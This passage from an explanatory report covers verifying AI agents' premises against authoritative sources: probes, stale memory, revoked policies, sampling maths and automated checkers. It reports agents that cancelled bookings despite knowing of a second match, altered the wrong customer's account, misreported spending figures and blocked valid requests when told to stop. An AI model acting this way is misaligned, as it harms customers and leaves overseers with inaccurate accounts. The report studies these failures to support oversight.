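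Asking for assumptions can also change the behaviour the operator wants to examine. When models scored their assumptions before replying, their replies could become more sycophantic. An operator who introduces a premise form should run a sample of requests with and without it to see whether any decisions change.

### Stated beliefs and internal ones

Asking a model can only reveal what it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared models' stated beliefs with information in their activations. Three open models played games with a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card in a version of poker. The researchers trained a simple program, called a probe, to predict the hidden fact from a model's activations just before it chose an action, and they also asked the model directly.

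The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, about a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the activations, and the model's answer was more accurate. They also checked whether the probes were computing the answers instead of reading them from the activations. A similar program given only the information in the prompt did about as well as the probes on one of the hidden facts, but was near chance on two harder ones.

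So a model can contain more accurate information than it reports. If the refund agent has read both the old and new policies, it might list "30 days" as a premise even though its activations also carry information about the 14-day window. A wrong list therefore doesn't show that the agent never received the right policy.

A correct list doesn't guarantee a correct action either. In a simple repeated game with two moves, a player who chose the best move given the probe's reading would have done better than the model in about 95% of games. The same problem appeared with the beliefs models stated. Adding the probe's reading to the prompt changed the models' moves but didn't consistently improve their results. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two moves but reopened in games with three.

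Probes can't easily replace asking the agent. They need access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service usually don't provide, and training cases with known right answers. Sobotka and colleagues also use "belief" to mean the most accurate information that a probe can extract, which may not be the information the agent acts on. If an agent has never seen the 14-day policy, a probe can't find the policy in its activations.

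### Doubts that don't stop an agent

An agent may act even after it identifies a doubtful premise. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 irreversible tasks, such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, which presupposes that only one reservation matches. They varied the search results the agents saw, and tested 36 earlier agents and three newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra.

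| What exists and what the search shows | Earlier agents that acted | Newer models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, shown | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two reservations, one shown with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two reservations, one shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two reservations, one shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two reservations, both shown | 20% | 0% |

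When the researchers asked separately how many reservations matched, most of the earlier agents correctly reported two, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite reported two 96% of the time and acted 80% of the time. Some agents mentioned the count in their reasoning just before cancelling. When the newer models saw a count of two, they always opened the second reservation and then never cancelled.

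The newer models were less careful on a customer-service benchmark. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode, and a search tool that returned only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, two of the newer models changed that customer's account in about one conversation in five. Across these retail tests, they also made 14 changes after questioning whether they had the right account. In ten of those cases, they had asked the user a question whose answer couldn't distinguish the two customers.

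The same study tested what happens when users make claims that a record contradicts. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the record shows one item. Among 27 earlier agents that usually acted when the claim was true, 28% of runs ended in deletion or a similar action when the user made the false claim, compared with 67% when the user made no claim. The user's stated premise seems to have prompted the agents to check it against the record.

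This is encouraging for premise elicitation, but here the user, not the agent, stated the premise. The benefit also disappeared in the reservation tasks. When users added that there was only one matching reservation, 18 earlier agents acted despite the count of two in 78% of runs, up from 65%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check a claim about the record they are about to change, but tend to trust a claim about other records unless they can see them. The two sets of tasks differ in several ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

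Telling the earlier agents to stop and ask when the records were ambiguous or contradicted the user cut cancellations under the count from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents used the instruction selectively. Another 16 also stopped acting on most requests where one record clearly matched. A shop that told its agent to stop at every doubtful premise could block many valid refunds.

All these tasks concerned facts about records, such as how many reservations existed. None tested whether an agent would doubt a rule, such as a refund window. An old help page that gives a refund window has no count or note to show that a newer one exists.

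The researchers prove a result that applies to this case. Let α_w(π) be the probability that an agent π acts before asking anyone, in situation w. Suppose that every lookup the agent may use returns the same results in two situations, w and w′, and that its instructions are also the same. Then

α_w(π) = α_w′(π).

In one situation, the shop still has a 30-day refund window. In the other, the window has changed to 14 days, but the agent can find only the old help page. The agent sees the same information in both, so it must pay refund requests made on day 20 equally often. If a premise form makes the agent more hesitant, it reduces payments by the same amount in both situations, so it can't by itself make the agent stop only when the policy has changed. Someone has to compare the window on the form with a source the agent hasn't used.

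## Spot checks against authoritative sources

A spot check compares one of an agent's decisions or premises with an authoritative source, the record that settles what the policy or fact is. To check a decision, a reviewer takes a request the agent has handled, works out what the current policy requires, and sees whether the agent did that. To check a premise, the reviewer takes a statement such as "our refund window is 30 days" and looks up the window.

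Checking the premise takes far less work in the refund agent's case, because one lookup exposes the cause of 1,200 wrong payments a month. But the reviewer has to know that the agent relies on the premise, and agents may leave premises out of their lists and explanations. Checking a decision doesn't depend on anything the agent reports. It can also catch slips, and cases where the agent had the right rule but didn't follow it. But it reveals a mistaken rule only if the sample includes a request that the rule gets wrong.

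### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share q of an agent's decisions are wrong, and a reviewer picks n decisions at random to check. Each check has a probability of 1 − q of landing on a right decision, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For the refund agent, q is 0.12. The chance that 50 checks all miss is 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.002, so they find at least one error 99.8% of the time. To find an error with probability c, the reviewer needs

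n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q).

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance that 50 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 99.8% | 24 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |

The last row could represent the headphones that the agent wrongly treats as final sale, if customers try to return 50 pairs a month. A reviewer who checked 50 random decisions would probably miss the problem. If all 50 checks found no errors, up to about 5.8% of the agent's decisions could still be wrong, because only a higher error rate would put at least one error in a sample of 50 at least 95% of the time.

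The shop can do better by choosing which decisions to check. If it sells 200 products, it could check one refused request for each, which takes 200 checks instead of 598 and is certain to include the headphones. If it suspects the refund window, a few discriminating cases from days 15 to 30 are enough. But sorting requests by product wouldn't help much with a mistaken rule about, say, customers who pay by gift card.

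The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer recognises only a share s of them, the chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − sq)ⁿ. A reviewer who works from the old 30-day page recognises none of them, so s is 0 and the chance is zero for any sample size.

### What makes a source authoritative

A reviewer should therefore ask four questions about a source before relying on it.

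| Question | How a refund check could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Who issued it? | The reviewer uses the support team's summary, but the manager sets the policy |
| What does it cover? | The reviewer applies the window for online orders to something the customer bought in a shop |
| When does it take effect? | The reviewer applies the new window to a request from the week before it began |
| Has anything replaced it? | The reviewer uses an official policy that has a newer version |

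Which source is authoritative depends on the subject. The manager can settle how long the refund window is, but not when a parcel arrived. The carrier's delivery record is a better source for that.

An old document often doesn't mention its successor, so it can be hard to tell whether it has been replaced. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which analyses UK and EU documents on AI in public services, treated an official document as current if it carried no notice of withdrawal, archiving or replacement. The study acknowledges that this doesn't show every provision already applied. The July 2025 version of one piece of European Commission guidance was unavailable, so the study used the 2023 text and identified it as older. A shop reviewer who relied on the absence of a notice could easily accept the old help page.

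Search tools can miss the newer document too. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a flaw in a software package still has no fix. The original warning closely matches the question and states that no fix exists. The release note announcing the fix uses different words, and a search tool that sorts by similarity of meaning ranks it 420th out of 2,300 documents. A search that returns only the top five documents can't return the newer document if at least five others match the question more closely.

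Bacellar's remedy has two stages. The system finds a set A of documents that match the question, then adds anything about the same subject that replaces one of them:

cl(A) = A ∪ {d′ : d′ replaces some d in A}.

It then keeps only the documents in cl(A) that have no replacement. For the refund agent, A might contain just the 30-day page, so the system would add the 14-day policy and drop the 30-day page.

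| Documents | Success with ordinary search | Success with two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| Security advisories | 27.0% | 97.5% |
| US Supreme Court rulings | 17.2% | 92.6% |
| US drug records | 6.4% | 77.4% |

These figures count a search as successful only if it leads to the right answer and returns a replacement for every outdated document it finds. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini answered questions about software flaws that already had a fix. In 39% of cases with ordinary search and 16% with the two-stage version, it answered that there was no fix.

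The second stage needs a record of which document replaces which, or a reliable rule for working it out. The newest document isn't always the right one. Bacellar notes that authority can depend on rank instead of date, as when a statute outranks case law. Similarly, a shop's company-wide policy might outrank a newer note from one branch.

### Correct provenance, stale record

Provenance is the link from a stored statement to the record it came from. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains the note "refund window: 30 days (refund policy, version 3)". A reviewer who follows the link finds version 3, which does give 30 days. The note is still a stale record, because version 4 has since replaced version 3.

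*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for an agent that returns to a shared project after a break. The agent's saved itinerary correctly records the original hotel booking, but the rest of the team has since changed hotels. The paper's system tests each stored record for authorisation, current validity, relevance to the task and provenance, and the agent can use only records that pass all four tests. A record can still pass the provenance test when its source is wrong.

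TRACE helped most when nobody had explicitly withdrawn an outdated record. For example, a change of destination makes a saved train recommendation useless even if no later message mentions the train. On a benchmark of such changes, TRACE scored 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points higher than the best alternative in the main comparison, while processing about 2.3 times as much text. A method that revises the memory as updates arrive was more accurate still, but needed even more processing. When updates explicitly replaced old information, TRACE had no consistent advantage.

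A shop that replaces version 3 with version 4 is in the easier situation, if its memory system acts on the replacement. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this by loading five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the revoked policy allowed a software release with one reviewer's approval, and the current policy prohibited this.

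None of the five systems enforced the revocation in every case. Some failed to record it, some recorded it but hid it from the application, and some made it visible but returned the old policy anyway. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers overrode a default setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The agents saw the text of the policies without their dates or status, so they could not tell which was current.

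A provenance check would pass the revoked policy, because the organisation really did issue it. Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks validity each time an agent reads from memory. It withholds a revoked policy if the memory system shows the revocation or if the two policies have incompatible values. If the new 14-day policy never reaches the memory system, the filter has nothing to compare the old policy with.

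### Which memories agents choose to check

An agent can also check its own premises if it can look up the records behind them. But lookups take time, so an agent with many memories has to choose which to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied this choice with sixteen language models.

In the main scenario, an agent plans business experiments for a fictional software company. It inherits six one-line memories from earlier sessions, each linked to an archived record, and can look up two records before acting. According to one memory, discounts attracted new customers but hurt renewals and should not be used again. That advice was withdrawn in a newer record, and the agent gets both the old and new records if it looks up the memory. A competitor then cuts its prices a second time, which makes a discount tempting, and the agent decides what to do.

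Agents looked up the discount memory in 20.1% of episodes in the first run, with six models, and in 23.1% in a repeat with new wording. Two random lookups would have reached it 33.3% of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the warning with neutral text, agents checked the memory in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes. The experiment doesn't establish why. The warning may have made the question look settled, or led agents to rule out discounts and use their lookups on the remaining options.

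The agents followed the outdated warning in 77.3% of episodes in the first run, 74.7% in the repeat, and 74.7% in a different scenario where they had to choose a supplier. Almost all of the problem was in what the agents chose to look up. In the first run, agents that found the newer record followed it in all 32 episodes, while those that didn't find it made the decision that record supported in only 2 of 118.

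Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two lookups so that the archive always returned the record behind the outdated warning. The table shows how many decisions agreed with the current record.

| Run | Agent chose both lookups | One lookup redirected | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 | 74.0 points |
| Repeat with new wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 72.7 points |
| Choosing a supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 | 61.3 points |
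| Choosing a supplier, corrected | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 | 73.3 points |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 | 62.0 points |

The original supplier scenario contained an inconsistent deadline, which gave agents a reason to reject the new supplier even after seeing the current record. Correcting the deadline raised the gain to about the level of the first two runs. When the warning was still valid, redirecting a lookup changed the original six models' decisions by no more than two points.

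An operator can't use this method to schedule checks, because it relies on the experimenter's knowledge of which memory matters. An operator who already knew that the discount warning was outdated would correct it. The result shows how much agents could gain from the same two lookups if they used them well.

Nakayashiki also tried a one-sentence instruction that doesn't require this knowledge, telling agents to prefer memories that state a limit or prohibition on one of the options. The agents had three such memories, one of them outdated. With the instruction, all 150 decisions agreed with the current record, up from 16 without it. An instruction to prefer the oldest memories had no effect.

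This is an impressive result, but the test favoured the instruction. An agent with two lookups, choosing at random among the three prohibitions, would check the outdated one two thirds of the time. With only one lookup, agents checked it in 43.7% of episodes, compared with 33% by chance. The outdated prohibition also applied to the most tempting option, so agents had a good reason to check it first. If it had applied to another option, they might have used both lookups on prohibitions that were still valid.

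Giving agents more lookups also helped. They reached the outdated warning in 5.3% of episodes with one lookup, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four, compared with the 66.7% expected by chance with four. With four lookups, redirecting one added only 10.7 points. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory did not clearly help.

These experiments used small, scripted sets of memories, and they don't show how often warnings become outdated in deployed agents. They do suggest instructing the refund agent to look up the current version of any time limit or exclusion before acting on it.

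The wording of such an instruction needs testing. A follow-up paper, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), compared ways of telling an agent which memory to check first. Across six models, describing the kind of memory to check worked in 91.2% of episodes, and giving only its identification number worked in 56.2%. Claude Opus 5 followed the description in all 40 attempts and the number in none. In a later run, adding the number after the description cut the model's successes from 40 out of 40 to zero. When the warning was outdated, the description lowered the share of Claude Fable 5.1's decisions that agreed with the current record by 32 points.

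### Showing the agent the current value

The shop could avoid relying on the agent's choice by having a program look up the refund window before every payment. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing an agent the current value helps when the value has changed during a task. In one task, Claude Opus 5 booked a clinic appointment, and the clinic's location changed without announcement after the agent had seen it.

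| What the agent saw before confirming | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The reminder, the link and the current location | 15 of 16 |

The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 attempts where it saw the reminder without the location. Showing the location still had a statistically significant advantage over giving only the reminder after a correction for all the tests in the paper. It may have helped partly by saving actions, because the agent could take at most 48 and following the link would have used some of them.

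In a second task, agents approved insurance claims. The right payment was the claim minus the deductible, up to a limit in the insurer's policy, and that limit changed before the agent approved the payment. Opus 5 succeeded in all ten attempts without extra information because it looked up the policy again each time. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten attempts without the current policy on screen and nine of ten with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero successes to five. Sonnet's improvement was statistically significant in the planned test but not after correcting for multiple tests, and Gemini's was not significant.

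A difference in the instructions may explain why Opus 5 checked the insurance limit but rarely checked the clinic's location. The insurance task referred to the policy in force at approval, and the clinic task had no similar wording. A shop could try telling its agent to apply the policy in force when it issues the refund, though the experiment didn't test this wording separately.

*Deny Without Disabling* also supports looking up the policy just before acting. Agents that acted on a stored copy of a changed policy took a wrong action in 120 of 240 cases. When they reread the current policy first, they took one wrong action and completed all 120 authorised ones. Adding the version check described earlier prevented the remaining wrong action, but agents then completed only 83 of the 120 authorised actions.

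### Agents that read the policy and don't follow it

As in the handbook tests, an agent that reads the current policy may still not follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a customer who wants compensation for a service outage. Company policy requires the agent to open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declines, the agent must offer a 50% service credit, and it can pay a refund only if the customer declines that too.

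In one scenario, the customer turns down the extension and asks for a refund, so the agent should offer the credit. The researchers ran six models five times each in three set-ups. In the first, the agent had every tool from the start. In the second, a coordinating agent passed work to specialists. In the third, the agent used Skilder, the researchers' own commercial product, which gives an agent tools and instructions for one role at a time.

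| Result, out of 30 attempts | All tools at once | Specialist agents | Skilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the current policy | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Recorded the credit offer | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Paid no refund before the customer declined the credit | 29 | 26 | 30 |
| Met every requirement | 20 | 9 | 19 |

The agents retrieved the right policy in all 90 attempts, but between a third and 70% of attempts failed. A reviewer who checked only which policy they had retrieved would have passed every attempt. Few of the failures involved paying too early. Some may have resembled the main problem in a related scenario, where agents described an offer to the customer without using the tool that records it.

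Stettler and colleagues also tested a program that blocks a refund until the agent has completed the earlier steps. Without the program, agents paid too early in 9 of 30 attempts with all tools at once, 18 with specialist agents and 5 with Skilder. The researchers added the program to the all-tools and Skilder set-ups, and no agent in either paid too early. Complete successes rose from 20 to 27 with all tools at once but fell from 25 to 24 with Skilder, partly because some agents didn't recover after the program blocked them.

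A program like this enforces whatever refund window someone has entered, so it would help the shop only if that window were 14 days.

### Automated checks that cite their evidence

Checking decisions by hand takes time, so a shop might want to automate it. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called Sauron that judges whether an agent's work meets a list of requirements. The system ties each claim it relies on to a specific place in a source:

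1. A model searches the record of the agent's actions and the final state of its files and data.
2. It proposes a claim, such as "the stored savings goal is $20,000", together with the exact location of the evidence.
3. A separate step retrieves whatever is at that location. It compares exact values mechanically, and sends claims that need interpretation to another model, which sees only the claim and the cited passage.
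4. If the location doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, the system rejects the claim and gives a reason.
5. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and saves them with the verdict.

In one example, an agent reported a customer's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. Sauron found both figures and marked the requirement as unmet.

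The researchers tested Sauron on 2,586 requirements from 100 personal-assistant tasks, which people had already judged. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of those it marked as unmet were unmet. Sauron and the people disagreed on 65 requirements, and in 62 of these they differed over how to interpret the requirement, not what the evidence showed. In a second test, the researchers planted faults in otherwise sound work. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the sound versions.

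It did less well on naturally occurring errors in recordings of other agents. With the same model, it located 73% of the errors that annotators had marked in one set of recordings, and 43% in a set about software. It got both the location and the type right for 44% of the errors in the first set and 10% in the second. The recordings didn't include the final state of the agents' files, which made the task harder.

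Even a low false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. Suppose a checker working from the right policy reviewed the shop's 10,000 monthly decisions, catching 97% of the wrong ones and mistakenly flagging 2% of the right ones. If 1,200 decisions were wrong, it would flag 1,164 of them along with 176 right ones, so most flags would be real. If only 50 were wrong, it would flag about 48 of them along with 199 right ones, so four out of five flags would be false alarms.

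Sauron checks an agent's work against the task's requirements and what happened during the task, so it could confirm the 30-day window that the refund agent took from the old help page. To catch the error, the shop would have to require that the window match the current policy and give Sauron access to that policy.

### When the source is incomplete or wrong

All these checks work only if the right answer exists and a reviewer can find it. Real policies have gaps, contradictions and mistakes. The missing clause that led support agents to send audit-log requests to the wrong team was one such gap. When the policy is flawed, a reviewer who insists on an answer from the documents may invent a rule, just as an agent might. The reviewer should instead ask whoever has the authority to change the policy.

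| What the reviewer finds | Refund example | What the owner must decide |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the case | The policy doesn't mention gift cards | What the rule should be |
| Two current documents conflict | One page gives 14 days and another gives 30, and neither replaces the other | Which one applies |
| A new version awaits approval | The 14-day policy has arrived, but nobody has approved it | Which version applies in the meantime |
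| A case straddles a change | The customer bought the item under the old policy and returned it under the new one | Whether the old window still applies |
| The rule seems to defeat its purpose | The window closes before some parcels arrive | Whether to keep the rule |

The lender that kept checking exempt customers had the third problem. Even the human review that Guda and colleagues propose needs someone to decide which version applies. For the last row, the agent should normally keep following the written rule until the owner changes it. Otherwise, each reviewer could replace the policy with their own.

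The owner isn't necessarily the most senior person available. In the handbook tests, for example, the vice-president who ordered a dismissal had no authority to do so.

Owners can also be wrong. A manager may misremember the refund window or give two reviewers different answers. The shop should ask for a written decision that states what it covers and when it takes effect, and add that decision to the policy. The manager also can't settle questions of fact. If the carrier's record lists a parcel as delivered on 3 May and the customer has evidence that it came a week later, somebody has to investigate.

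Asking the owner doesn't have to take much time, because one decision can settle many requests. If the manager decides that gift cards have the same 14-day window as everything else and adds this to the policy, reviewers can check every later gift-card request without asking again.
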